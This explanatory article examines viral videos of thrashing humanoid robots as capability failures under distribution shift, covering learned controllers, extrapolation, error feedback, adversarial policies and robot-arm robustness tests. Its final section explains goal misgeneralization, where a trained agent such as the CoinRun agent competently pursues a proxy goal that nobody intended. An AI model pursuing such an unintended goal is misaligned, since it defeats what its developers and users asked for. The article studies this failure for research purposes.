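# Flailing robot controllers as a lesson about capability failure under distribution shift

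## The thrashing robots and how their controllers work

A humanoid robot stays on its feet because a program reads its sensors and corrects its joints many times a second. In many newer robots, this program is a neural network that engineers train in simulation and then copy onto the robot. A trained system can fail in conditions unlike those it was trained in, and researchers who study the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) distinguish two kinds of such failure. In a capability failure, the system stops acting competently toward any goal, while in goal misgeneralization it competently pursues a goal that nobody intended. Three videos of thrashing humanoid robots, from May 2025, July 2025 and August 2026, spread widely online, and many viewers took the movement for an attack or an attempt to escape. At least one of the videos probably shows a capability failure.

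### The three videos

The best-documented case comes from REK, a company that builds a combat sport around humanoid robots. On 19 July 2025 Cix Liv, who calls himself REK's chief robot fighter, posted a video of the company's robot DeREK hanging from a crane and flailing its arms and legs so hard that the crane comes down with it. In Futurism's transcript of what follows, a woman, presumably REK's chief technology officer Amanda Watson, asks what that was and apologises, and Liv asks the others what they had run.

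Liv answered in a follow-up post: "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground." A policy is the trained function that turns what a robot senses into its next action, and a full-body policy controls all the joints together. By his account, someone at REK started software meant for a standing robot while the robot hung in the air. Liv later told the journalist Ashlee Vance the same thing, according to a second Futurism article.

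This is the operator's account of his own accident. When *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* (Ngo, 2025) covered the clip four days after the post, nobody had independently verified it, and some viewers suspected a publicity stunt. They had a reason, because Liv's first post asked people to make the video go viral so that he could pay for repairs. But his explanation blames his own team, and it is specific enough that another engineer could test it by hanging up a robot and starting the same kind of software. The main reason to take it seriously is that it fits what engineers know about these controllers.

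Sources disagree even on DeREK's model. Futurism identified the robot as a G1 and Ngo as an H1, both humanoids from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. A machine-written entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing*, also lists it as an H1. The H1 could do a bystander much more harm. It stands 1.8 metres tall, weighs 47 kilograms and can produce a joint torque of 360 newton-metres, according to New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?*. For the G1, Dezeen's *Unitree G1 Robot by Unitree* gives 1.32 metres, about 35 kilograms and at most 120 newton-metres. At the end of a one-metre lever, those torques would hold up about 37 and 12 kilograms respectively.

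Fox News called the robot DeREX and said the scene took place in a factory in China, which is almost certainly a mistake. Vance (2025) reported in *Inside San Francisco's Robot Fight Club* that REK works out of a warehouse in San Francisco, and the voices in the video appear to belong to REK's people. Fox had probably confused the clip with an earlier one.

The earlier clip, from a security camera, appeared around the start of May 2025. *Humanoid robot goes on 'attack' in chilling viral video* (Schmidbauer, 2025) describes a robot hanging dormant from a crane-like frame while two men talk beside it. The robot then flails, the men try to get out of its way, and a computer monitor ends up on the floor. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that the robot also dragged its stand along, and heise online's *Malfunction* reported that nobody was hurt.

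The clip is undated, and the factory is unidentified. Most outlets call the robot an H1, though TechSpot said only that it resembled one. Unitree had not commented on whether the footage was authentic.

The accounts also disagree about how the thrashing ended. According to Boing Boing, a worker pulled the crane back and the robot stopped moving once it hung in the air. Ngo (2025), in *Which humanoid robot shocked the internet by attacking factory workers?*, writes that one of the men regained control by adjusting the support. According to heise online, an engineer repositioned the frame and also switched the robot off. The machine-written entry in the OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) says the robot was brought under control only after a complete power shutdown. The disagreement matters for the diagnosis. If the robot stopped because its feet left the floor, the factory clip is close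 to the reverse of DeREK's, where, on Liv's account, the only problem was that the robot's feet were in the air. If somebody cut the power at about the same moment, the lifting may have had nothing to do with why the robot stopped.

The usual explanation of the factory clip is that the robot was hanging by its head, the tether upset its sense of balance, and it made violent corrections for a fall that was not happening. New Atlas traced this idea to a YouTube channel, noted that Unitree had confirmed none of it, and added that the handlers might have run a program that misfired. Knutsson's *'CyberGuy': Humanoid robot malfunctions, sparks viral panic* presents the same idea as a settled finding of unnamed "engineers and robotics experts" and "investigators". Both articles also give the H1's torque as 365 pound-feet, but the correct figure is 360 newton-metres, or about 266 pound-feet. Because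 they share this mistake, one probably drew on the other, or both drew on a third article. The tether explanation may well be true, but it is still a guess, and the number of outlets repeating it is little evidence either way.

The third video comes from the World Robot Conference in Beijing, held from 19 to 23 August 2026. RIA Novosti's *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу, как "капризный ребенок"* (2026), relying on the Chinese portal Cnwest, reports that a visitor filmed a robot that collapsed at one of the stands and rolled on the floor while staff failed to bring it under control. NDTV adds that the robot lay on its back, moving its arms and legs violently, and that engineers had trouble powering it down.

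The only specific cause reported is a lost remote-control connection. NDTV writes that the connection "reportedly failed", and the X post it reproduces is no more definite. Abdulrahman (2026), in *Robot Runs Wild After Remote Failure At Beijing World Robot Conference*, gives the same cause. Neither report names the robot's maker or model, or cites a witness from the stand. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* groups the thrashing with several unrelated crashes in one entry and attributes them all to "technical failures".

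A lost connection would explain why nobody could command the robot, but not why its limbs kept moving, since a robot without commands could just as well go limp. A walking controller may have kept running after the robot fell on its back, a position the controller may never have encountered in training. Another possibility is that a sensor or motor failed. None of these reports identifies the robot's software, so nobody has established that a mismatch between training and use caused the thrashing in Beijing, even though the footage looks like DeREK's.

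A fourth video often appears alongside these three, but it probably shows something different. In February 2025 an H1 at a festival in China lurched toward a spectator behind a barrier, and security staff pulled it away. TechSpot and Ngo place the festival in Tianjin, while Popular Science's *2025 proved humanoid robots are here to stay. And fall down* (2025) places it in Taishan, in Guangdong Province. New Atlas could not verify this clip either. Popular Science considers it much more likely that the robot tripped over part of the barrier and flailed forward to regain its balance than that it targeted anyone. If that is right, the controller was doing its ordinary job of catching a stumble, and a person happened to be standing in the direction the robot stumbled. This robot was upright on a floor and had a real fall to correct, whereas DeREK had no floor under it and nothing that its leg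 movements could have corrected.

### How a learned whole-body controller works

Roboticists used to write the rules of balance by hand. They described a simplified version of the robot in equations, treating a leg as a kind of upside-down pendulum, and designed algorithms to coordinate each movement. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) reports that engineers now train a neural network to act as a whole-body controller, a single policy that commands the robot's joints together to balance and move. Scott Kuindersma, who worked for many years at the robot maker Boston Dynamics, told the magazine that the pendulum model of the leg has "just gone by the wayside".

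The training method is reinforcement learning, which amounts to trial and error with a score. The network first moves a simulated robot more or less at random. The simulator computes the results, and a formula turns them into a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the network so that movements with higher total reward become more likely, and the process repeats. Kyle Morgenstein, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, described this process in a webinar for the robotics company Humanoid. He usually runs about 4,000 simulated robots in parallel, which a consumer graphics card can handle, for 20,000 to 30,000 rounds of adjustment.

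Engineers write the reward themselves, and Morgenstein splits it into two parts. The task rewards are large and positive, and they define what the robot is supposed to be doing, such as walking at the speed that somebody commands. A common form is

exp(−error² / σ²)

where the error is the gap between the commanded speed and the actual speed, and σ sets how much error the score forgives. The value is 1 when the robot matches the command exactly and sinks toward 0 along a bell curve as the gap grows. The penalties are smaller. They subtract from the score for wasted energy, for abrupt accelerations of the joints and for pushing a joint past its desired limits. Because the task rewards are so much larger, the policy picks up the main behaviour first and looks ugly doing it. Morgenstein therefore trains for two to five times longer than the score seems to require, and in that extra time the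 penalties smooth the movement out.

Falling over normally ends a simulated run. If the penalties outweigh the rewards, the robot loses points for every moment the run continues, so the policy learns to get the best score by throwing the robot to the ground. Morgenstein avoids this by keeping the total reward positive. He suspects that a heavy penalty for falling causes the "drunken" gait of some humanoids, which take many small, quick steps because their training made staying upright matter more than anything else.

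In the standard recipe, this scoring ends before the network runs on the real robot. Engineers copy the finished network over with its internal numbers fixed, and it then only converts observations into actions. It keeps no record of how well the robot is doing.

What does it observe? Morgenstein's list is short:

- the velocity of the body;
- its orientation, which engineers usually supply as the direction of gravity relative to the torso;
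- the state of each joint, meaning its angle and how fast it is turning;
- the network's own last action;
- the command, for example to walk forward at one metre per second.

He insists that a well-understood robot needs nothing else to walk, and that readings from a single moment are enough. Some items on the list are estimates. Many Unitree robots, he says, do not come with a good estimate of their own velocity, so the engineer has to build or train an estimator.

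Nothing in this list directly measures whether the feet are touching anything, which matters for a hanging robot. Some teams add an estimate of contact. Morgenstein describes a small trained module from the Korean institute KAIST that estimates velocity, foot height and foot contact from the other readings. Liv did not say, in the posts that the press quoted, whether DeREK's policy had anything similar.

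### From the network's output to the motor

About fifty times a second the network puts out a new action, one number for each joint that it controls. The number is not yet a force. In the usual arrangement it goes into a simple formula, and the formula sets the torque, or turning force, at the joint:

torque = Kp × (reference position + scale × action − actual position) − Kd × joint velocity

The *reference position* is typically the joint's angle in a normal standing pose. The *action* is the network's output, and the *scale* converts it into an angle that is added to the reference position to give a target. Subtracting the *actual position* leaves the distance the joint still has to turn. *Kp* is a stiffness, the amount of torque per unit of distance, as in a spring. The last term works like a shock absorber, opposing the joint's motion with a torque equal to *Kd* times its velocity.

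Each joint behaves like a damped spring, and the network updates the spring's target position fifty times a second. If the action is zero, the spring pulls the joint back to the standing pose.

The formula itself runs much faster than the network, thousands or even tens of thousands of times a second. In Morgenstein's example the motor's own electronics recompute the torque 40,000 times a second, which makes 800 torque updates for every new action. Between two actions the target stands still for a fiftieth of a second, and the spring and damper do what they can with it. He also points out that the formula can be written in another way:

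torque = [Kp × (reference position − actual position) − Kd × joint velocity] + Kp × scale × action

The arithmetic is the same, but the bracket is now a fixed tendency to return to the standing pose, and the last term is a push that the network adds and holds steady until its next action. He finds this version more useful for choosing the stiffness because it shows that the network determines most of what the robot does, while the spring only nudges it toward standing and removes some of the jitter.

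The formula can give a torque larger than the motor can deliver. When it does, the robot applies the motor's maximum torque instead. Engineers call this saturation. How soon it sets in depends on the stiffness, Kp. Morgenstein's rule of thumb is to choose Kp so that a joint at one end of its range, with its target at the other end, receives exactly the maximum torque, and then to set Kd to about a twentieth of Kp.

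Suppose a joint has the H1's maximum torque of 360 newton-metres and, for illustration, can turn through 2 radians (about 115 degrees). The rule gives a Kp of 180 newton-metres per radian and a Kd of 9. If the network sets a target half a radian away, the spring term produces 90 newton-metres, a quarter of the motor's maximum. If the joint were four times as stiff, the same target would produce the full 360, as would any target farther away. The motor would go from zero to full torque over such a small range of targets that the joint would work almost like a switch, at full force in one direction or the other. Engineers call this bang-bang control.

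Morgenstein advises against high stiffness in training because it can make different commands produce the same movement. If commands of half a radian and a whole radian both produce the maximum torque, they get the same score, and the training algorithm learns nothing from comparing them. The resulting policy is jittery and often fails to settle. Some real robots cannot measure and deliver torque accurately enough for soft joints to work, and he describes how engineers then train a second, stiffer policy to imitate the soft one. Liv's one-sentence explanation does not give the stiffness at which DeREK was running.

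Soft joints can saturate too. In the example above, a soft joint reaches its torque limit once the target is 2 radians away. The formula as written does not restrict the target to angles the joint can reach, so a large enough output from the network will saturate the joint, and outputs can become large in unfamiliar conditions. The formula also has no term for the floor, so it computes the same torque for a leg that carries 47 kilograms as for a leg that swings in the air.

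### Training distribution and distribution shift

The training distribution is the range of situations a system encounters during training and how often it encounters each one. For a walking robot, engineers largely build this distribution themselves. They choose the ground, the commands and how the robot starts each run, and they often randomise the terrain so that a real floor will resemble something the policy has already handled.

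They also change the mixture as training goes on. In a scheme that Morgenstein describes, simulated robots begin on nearly flat ground. A robot moves on to harder terrain with higher steps if it succeeds more than 75 percent of the time, and goes back to easier ground if it succeeds less than 50 percent of the time. When he and a colleague wanted Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, to run at more than 5 metres per second, they first asked for up to 1 metre per second, then 2, then 3. If they had asked for 5 at the start, a robot that could not yet walk would have earned almost no reward and learned almost nothing.

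The training terrain is varied, with flat ground, stairs, pits and pyramids, but the robot always has ground under its feet. Zhuang and Zhao (2025) observe in *Embrace Contacts* that earlier humanoid research treated the robot as a two-legged platform that touches the world only with its feet and hands. That research did not cover sitting, lying down or rolling over, and dangling from a crane is even further from what it covered.

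Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system met in training and those it meets in use. A little shift is always present, since no simulator gets the friction in a real joint exactly right, and a decent policy can handle it. A situation entirely outside the training range is out of distribution, and training gives no particular reason to expect sensible actions there.

A hanging robot can be out of distribution without its situation looking strange at first. Suppose that DeREK hung upright with its legs near their standing pose. Gravity then pointed the usual way relative to the torso, the joint angles were ordinary, and the body was hardly moving. Each reading on Morgenstein's list could have been close to values from training, but the robot's actions now had different effects. When a standing robot straightens a leg, the floor pushes back and the body rises or tilts,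 whereas a hanging robot's leg moves through the air and its body sways a little on the rope. A network that had learned to steer the body by pushing on the floor could no longer do so, and if contact was not among its observations, none of its inputs directly showed that the feet had nothing to push against.

Whether a situation is out of distribution depends on how the robot was trained. Zhuang and Zhao set out to train a humanoid for the contacts that others had left out. *Embrace Collisions* (2025), an earlier version of the same work, describes a whole-body policy that follows commands on a real robot through unpredictable contacts and extreme torso rotations, including commands that the robot cannot quite carry out. For that robot, lying on its back is a position covered in training. Engineers could presumably also add hanging to a simulation and get a policy that hangs quietly. Mostly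 they have had no reason to, although robots often hang from frames. According to heise online, suspending a humanoid is a common precaution when engineers want to try out a movement without the robot tipping over. Liv's explanation ended with the advice "Don't do that," presumably because suspension also takes away the floor that a walking policy depends on.

The factory robot may have faced a different kind of distribution shift. TechSpot describes it as walking forward while it flailed, so its feet were probably on the floor. If the guess about the tether is right, the unfamiliar element was a pull at the head, a force that would not have been part of a controller's training for free walking.

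## Why a trained controller can fail violently in unfamiliar conditions

A robot whose controller fails in unfamiliar conditions could thrash, but it could also stand still or go limp. For it to thrash, the network has to output large commands, and the body's response to them has to lead to more large commands.

### What a network computes outside its training data

Training adjusts a network only on the situations that come up during training. In similar situations the output is usually sensible, because similar inputs tend to give similar outputs. In very different situations, training has never penalised bad outputs. For walking robots, there is often a clear limit to the situations covered in training. According to *Embrace Collisions*, earlier humanoid research generally ended a simulated run once the torso tilted past a set angle or sank below a set height, so those controllers never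 practised beyond these limits.

A neural network can fit almost any curve, but its output can be much simpler outside the range of its training data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied networks of ReLUs (rectified linear units), simple elements that pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network approximates a curve with many short straight pieces. They trained networks on curves such as parabolas and then tested them on inputs beyond the training range. Almost immediately outside that range, the output continued in a straight line along any direction away from the origin, the point where all inputs are zero. Straight lines fitted these outputs with a score above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit.

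Xu and colleagues proved this for an idealised case, a two-layer network that is infinitely wide and learns from squared errors in infinitely small steps. The slope of its output approaches a constant, and the remaining difference shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the distance from the origin. Real networks are finite and often deeper, but the same pattern appeared in experiments with other depths, widths and training settings.

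If an output changes linearly with an input, a large enough input will push it past any limit. Suppose a joint's target shifts by 0.1 radian for every radian per second of some measured velocity, and that training covered velocities up to 5 radians per second. The velocity then shifts the target by at most 0.5 radians in training, but by 2.5 radians at 25 radians per second. That is enough to saturate even a soft joint like the one in the earlier example, which reached full torque at 2 radians.

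Straight-line extrapolation can also be correct. Xu and colleagues showed that ReLU networks extrapolate well if the true relationship is linear and the training data vary in every direction. When one input stayed constant throughout training, or took only positive values, errors outside the training range were much larger. Missing combinations of features cause similar problems, as when the training photographs show camels only in deserts.

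This may matter for a robot on a crane. Each of its readings can be ordinary, but training may never have included the combination of a pushing leg and a torso that hardly moves. Xu and colleagues did not test robots, so this is an inference from their result.

Other research seems to point the opposite way. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight datasets of images and text, then tested them on increasingly strange inputs, such as rotated digits, noisy pictures and sketches in place of photographs. As the inputs became stranger, the outputs moved closer to a constant value, which was usually close to the best answer possible without seeing the input. For an image classifier, that answer gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data.

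Kang and colleagues traced this to how signals pass through the layers. Each layer responds mainly to the limited set of patterns produced by training inputs. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns poorly, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. The remaining signal comes mostly from the biases, which are constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. They also found exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network.

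The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of unfamiliar input. Xu and colleagues study what happens as an input's values grow. Kang and colleagues prove their result for inputs below a fixed size, and their images and texts are unusual mainly in their pattern. A robot arm that works from camera images receives inputs of this second kind. A walking controller receives far fewer numbers, but some of them, such as joint velocities, can rise far above anything in training, so Xu and colleagues' straight-line result is probably the better guide. Neither group tested a walking controller, though, and Kang and colleagues leave the main methods for training robots to future work.

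Only the straight-line result predicts extreme commands. If a walking controller's output instead drifted toward a constant near zero, the spring formula would pull every joint to the standing pose, and a suspended robot would hang there stiffly. But a constant output is not necessarily safe. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues scored networks 1 point for naming the right class of picture, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. A network trained to predict these scores abstained more often as the pictures became noisier. With ten classes, naming any particular class scores −3.5 on average, so a network near its constant output predicts the highest score for abstaining. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining had never been the correct label in its training.

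Xu and colleagues also tested networks with units that level off for large inputs, and these extrapolated differently. If the units just before the output layer are of this kind, the commands have a limit, but it may be above the point where a motor saturates. The public accounts of DeREK do not describe its network, so nobody outside REK can tell which pattern to expect.

### How errors feed on one another

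A controller's mistake changes what it observes next. Engineers call this arrangement a closed loop, and small errors can grow in it. An image classifier's mistake, by contrast, doesn't affect the next image it receives.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this for imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. Their result, as restated by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, is

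imitator's cost ≤ expert's cost + *T*²ε

Here *T* is the number of steps, each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and ε is the imitator's average chance of choosing a wrong action in situations the expert encounters. The *T*² arises because a mistake can happen at any of the *T* steps, and one mistake can take the imitator somewhere the expert never went. Training gives no guarantee there, so all the remaining steps, up to *T* of them, may go wrong.

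An imitator that errs once in a thousand actions and runs for 500 steps, or ten seconds at fifty actions a second, would make half a mistake on average if its mistakes had no consequences. The formula limits the extra cost to 250, half the maximum for the whole run, and real growth can come close to that limit. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. In training, the previous item is always correct, but in use it is the program's own prediction. With the same error rate and length, their formula for this example gives about 92 mistakes.

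Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation). The imitator acts, the expert supplies the right action for every situation the imitator reached, and the imitator trains again on all the data so far. The gap between the imitator's performance and the expert's then grows in proportion to the number of steps, *T*, instead of *T*², provided that the expert could recover from any single mistake with little loss of performance.

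Reinforcement learning in simulation has a similar advantage from the start, since the simulated robots have to deal with the results of their own stumbles. A walking controller trained this way has practised recovering, so in familiar conditions it is better off than Ross and Bagnell's imitator. But it practised in a simulator where a given action always had roughly the same effect. On a robot that responds differently, the recovery movements may themselves destabilise the robot.

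Ross and Bagnell's formula counts each action as right or wrong, which doesn't work for joint commands. A network that should output exactly 0.31 will practically never do so, so practically every action counts as a mistake and the formula gives no useful guarantee. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) instead measures how far the imitator's actions are from the expert's. It considers only systems that look safe, in which disturbances die out exponentially fast without any control and also die out under the expert's control.

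Even so, Simchowitz and colleagues proved that for some of these systems the imitator's error in use exceeds the best achievable error on the expert's data by a factor that grows like 1.05^*H*, where *H* is the number of steps. That factor doubles about every 14 steps and reaches about 130 after 100 steps. It stops growing at a ceiling that depends on how sharply the imitator's actions can change with the state.

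The proof makes several assumptions:

- the imitator learns only from recordings of the expert and cannot practise;
- it does not know how the system responds to actions;
- its actions depend smoothly on the current state, without any memory;
- any randomness in its actions is the same in every state.

It is also a worst-case result, so it shows that such systems exist, not that most systems are like this. The controllers Morgenstein describes also react to a single moment, but they practise in simulation, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

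In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, errors grew less when the imitator carried out four or eight actions in a row before checking the state again, a practice called action chunking. More varied demonstrations also help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies, on the grounds that changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent errors from growing exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system is unstable, meaning that disturbances grow unless corrected, no method of learning from recordings alone avoids exponential error growth in the worst case.

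The idea behind the proof is more relevant to a robot on a crane than the growth rate is. The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system steady but would destabilise the other, although both systems would settle down without any control. The recordings do not contain enough information to identify which system the imitator is controlling. In one simulation, the learned imitators eventually strayed farther than a controller that did nothing.

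A humanoid robot hanging from a crane will stay still if its motors do nothing. The constant corrections that keep a standing robot upright are useless there and may do harm.

### A worked example

The following example is an illustration and not a model of any robot. A single number *x* stands for the error that a controller has to remove, for instance a tilt. At each step the controller chooses an action *a*, and the error changes according to

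next *x* = *x* + *b* × *a*

The gain, *b*, is the change in the error caused by one unit of action. Training has produced the rule *a* = −2*x*, where *x* is the error and *a* is the action, so the action is opposite in direction to the error and twice its size. With *b* = 0.5, as in training, an error of 0.1 leads to an action of −0.2, which changes the error by −0.1 and removes it in one step.

When *b* is 1.5, the same rule starts from the same ordinary error of 0.1 and again produces an action of −0.2. But this action now changes the error by −0.3, so the error becomes −0.2. The next action is 0.4, which brings the error to 0.4, and the errors after that are −0.8 and 1.6. Each correction is in the right direction but three times too large, so the error changes sign and doubles at every step.

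A real motor has a limit, so suppose that *a* cannot go beyond 3 in either direction. At an error of 1.6 the rule gives −3.2, the motor delivers −3, and the error becomes −2.9. The rule then gives 5.8, the motor delivers 3, and the error returns to 1.6. The limit keeps the error from growing without bound, but the error still swings between 1.6 and −2.9 for as long as the system runs, with the motor at full force in every step.

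The rule still pushed toward zero at every step. The first observation was familiar, and only the effect of the controller's actions had changed. An engineer who checked whether the inputs lay in the training range would have found nothing wrong at the start, because the unusual inputs appeared later, as a result of those actions.

The example also shows how extrapolation and feedback combine. Suppose that training covered errors between −1 and 1. If the rule *a* = −2*x* continues in a straight line beyond that range, like the ReLU networks of Xu and colleagues, the swinging never ends. Suppose instead that the output drops to zero outside the range, a crude version of the reversion to a constant that Kang and colleagues found. The error still grows from 0.1 to 1.6, because each of those steps starts inside the range, but then the controller outputs zero and the system stops with an error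 of 1.6.

Other changes to *b* make the same rule fail in other ways:

| Gain *b* | What happens from a start at 0.1, with *a* limited to 3 | Comparable behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, as in training | The error is gone after one step | Normal operation |
| 0 | The error stays at 0.1 while the controller pushes with −0.2 forever | Freezing |
| 1 | The error alternates between 0.1 and −0.1 | A steady tremor |
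| 1.5 | The error grows, then swings between 1.6 and −2.9 at full force | Thrashing |
| −0.5 | The error goes to 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.6, 3.1, 4.6 and onward | Drifting off in one direction |

All of these are failures of competence, though only one looks like an attack. A standing robot would probably fall if it froze or drifted. How violent a failure is depends on how the body responds and how strong its motors are, and it is a poor measure of how badly the controller has failed. For example, the controller is as useless with *b* at 0 as it is with *b* at 1.5.

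Taking the floor away from under DeREK probably changes several gains at once. The leg motors no longer have to lift the body, so the same torque accelerates the joints much more, and corrections that suited the loaded leg may overshoot. A slight tilt of the torso would also remain, however much the controller moved the legs to correct it. Together, these effects could produce the movement in the video. This mechanism is plausible but unconfirmed, because the public accounts include no record of the commands or sensor readings. An engineer with such a record could check whether the joints began with small swings that grew, or whether the first commands were already at the limit.

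### Simulated humanoids with a strange opponent

In the worked example, the body's response had changed while the observations were ordinary at first. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, instead left the physics alone and changed what simulated humanoids observed. They took controllers that other researchers had trained for two-player games, in which each player observes its own body and the positions of its opponent's joints. These controllers had been trained for at least 680 million time steps against earlier versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues kept them fixed and trained new opponents against them for 20 million time steps, rewarding the new opponents for winning.

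In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. The original blocker won 47 percent of the time. The newly trained one won 86 percent of the time without ever standing up. It fell to the ground and lay in contorted positions, and the runner failed to cross the line even though its path was almost free.

To test whether the strange posture was responsible, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's readings of its opponent with fixed, typical values. Unable to see its opponent, the runner won 99 percent of games against the blocker on the ground. Against the original blocker, the same change raised the runner's losses from 47 percent of games to 78 percent. So the blocker on the ground had won almost entirely because of what the runner observed, rather than by getting in its way. The activity in the runner's network against this blocker also differed markedly from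 its activity against a normal opponent.

In a sumo game, where a player loses by falling, the trained opponent knelt in the middle of the ring. One of the three controllers fell over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle it. The kneeling opponent won 62 and 45 percent of games against the other two, less often than the best of the original opponents did.

Unfamiliar input does not always bring a humanoid down. Gleave and colleagues also tested opponents that moved at random and opponents that did not move at all. The controllers had presumably never met anything like them, yet these opponents won less than 1 percent of the time in the runner game and in sumo. In a penalty shootout they won 30 to 50 percent of the time. The serious failures mostly came from opponents trained to cause them. This suggests some caution about DeREK's case, since being outside the training distribution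 does not by itself make a collapse likely. However, DeREK had a larger problem than an odd opponent, because its own actions no longer had their usual effects while it was on the crane.

### Robot arms after small changes to the scene

Trained controllers for robot arms fail in a broader range of ways, most of them undramatic. Many newer arms run on vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket.

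Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, ran ten such models on LIBERO and then changed one thing at a time: the camera, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the light, the background, the noise in the images or the layout of the objects. The success rates of four of the models, in percent, give an idea of the range:

| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Layout | Background |
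|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 77.1 | 92.4 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 78.5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 34.3 | 80.0 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 70.3 | 67.7 |

A model's score on the unchanged tasks was a poor guide to its scores on the changed ones. π0-fast had the third-lowest score of the ten models on the unchanged tasks but the highest when the camera was changed. Models with a second camera on the wrist did better when the lighting changed, probably because the close-up view of the gripper and the object stays much the same. Three of these models still succeeded in 43 to 67 percent of attempts when Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera.

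Newer models have closed much of this gap. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 percent across all the LIBERO-Plus changes, 2.1 points more than the strongest earlier model in its comparison. With a changed starting pose it reaches 96.2 percent, while none of the ten models from 2025 exceeded 50.3 percent. Its developers fine-tuned it on the official LIBERO demonstrations. They say that changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of objects remain difficult.

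How much a new method helps also depends on the base network. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compares a new method, JAM, with a baseline on 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks, using two different base networks. With one network, only JAM succeeded in 71 of the tasks with a changed camera, and only the baseline succeeded in 9. With the other, those counts were 31 and 28, and the largest gain came with changes to the robot's starting state. Both papers report simulation results from the methods' own developers, so they show that many of the 2025 failures were avoidable, but not how the arms would perform in a real kitchen.

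The 2025 models often failed calmly. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that LIBERO's test tasks are almost copies of its training tasks, so a model can score above 90 percent by repeating memorised movements. When they moved the target object, the arm kept reaching for the old location. OpenVLA and π0 failed every time once the object had moved more than 0.2 simulator units. A newer model, π0.5, still sometimes succeeded up to about 0.4 units.

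When the object was removed altogether, the arm closed its gripper on empty air. This failure was mild compared with a humanoid's thrashing, and the difference may lie in the feedback. An arm that misses a bottle stays upright, and its next camera image looks much like the last one, so nothing drives it to make ever stronger corrections.

Some of the errors hardly looked like incompetence. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction to pick up the salad dressing with meaningless strings of letters, the arm picked up the dressing anyway. When Fei and colleagues changed an instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, with both in view, the arm still went for the soup in many trials.

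## Capability failure and goal misgeneralization defined

A robot arm that goes for the alphabet soup when told to get the tomato sauce still finds a can and steers toward it. A humanoid thrashing on a crane shows no such coordinated behavior. Both have failed at their task under distribution shift, and a test that records only success or failure would give both a zero.

### Robustness on two axes

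*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) suggests treating robustness as two quantities: how well a system's capabilities carry over to a new situation, and how well its objective carries over. If the capabilities do not carry over, the system "simply breaks". If they do but the objective does not, the system competently achieves something nobody asked for. Engineers usually treat robustness as one quantity, the drop in performance between familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

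Mikulik developed the idea with Joar Skalse, Chris van Merwijk and Evan Hubinger during their work on mesa-optimisers, which are trained systems that themselves search for actions that score well on some objective. Later authors kept the two axes but dropped the assumption that the system must search.

More robustness is always better on a single scale, but with two axes it is better only if both kinds improve together, because a system that keeps its skills in a new situation may use them for the wrong objective. The drawback of using two axes, as Mikulik admits, is that they lack the obvious measurement that the single scale has. A reader with the username William_S proposed a way to measure capability: infer from the system's behaviour what reward it seems to be after, then count how much training a new system needs to earn as much of that reward.

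### CoinRun, keys and chests

Mikulik's note contained no experiment. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) ran what was, to their knowledge, the first one in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers often cite this work under Langosco's name. Its later version replaces "objective robustness failure" with "goal misgeneralization", a term that Rohin Shah of DeepMind had proposed.

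The experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game. A character starts at the left end of a level, has to get past obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character. A program generates the levels, so memorising one route does not help. Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the end. They then tested it with the coin in random places that it could still reach.

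The agent generally ignored the coin. It got past the obstacles to the end of the level and touched the coin only by accident. Every coin in training had been at the far right, so "go to the coin" and "go to the far right" had earned the same reward. Reaching the far right was a proxy, meaning something that coincides with the intended goal in training but may not in use.

Koch and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of the training levels, and tested them all on levels where it was always placed at random. They counted it as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and separately as an objective failure if it missed the coin and reached the end of the level. Objective failures became rarer as the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin grew, and even 2 percent reduced them a great deal.

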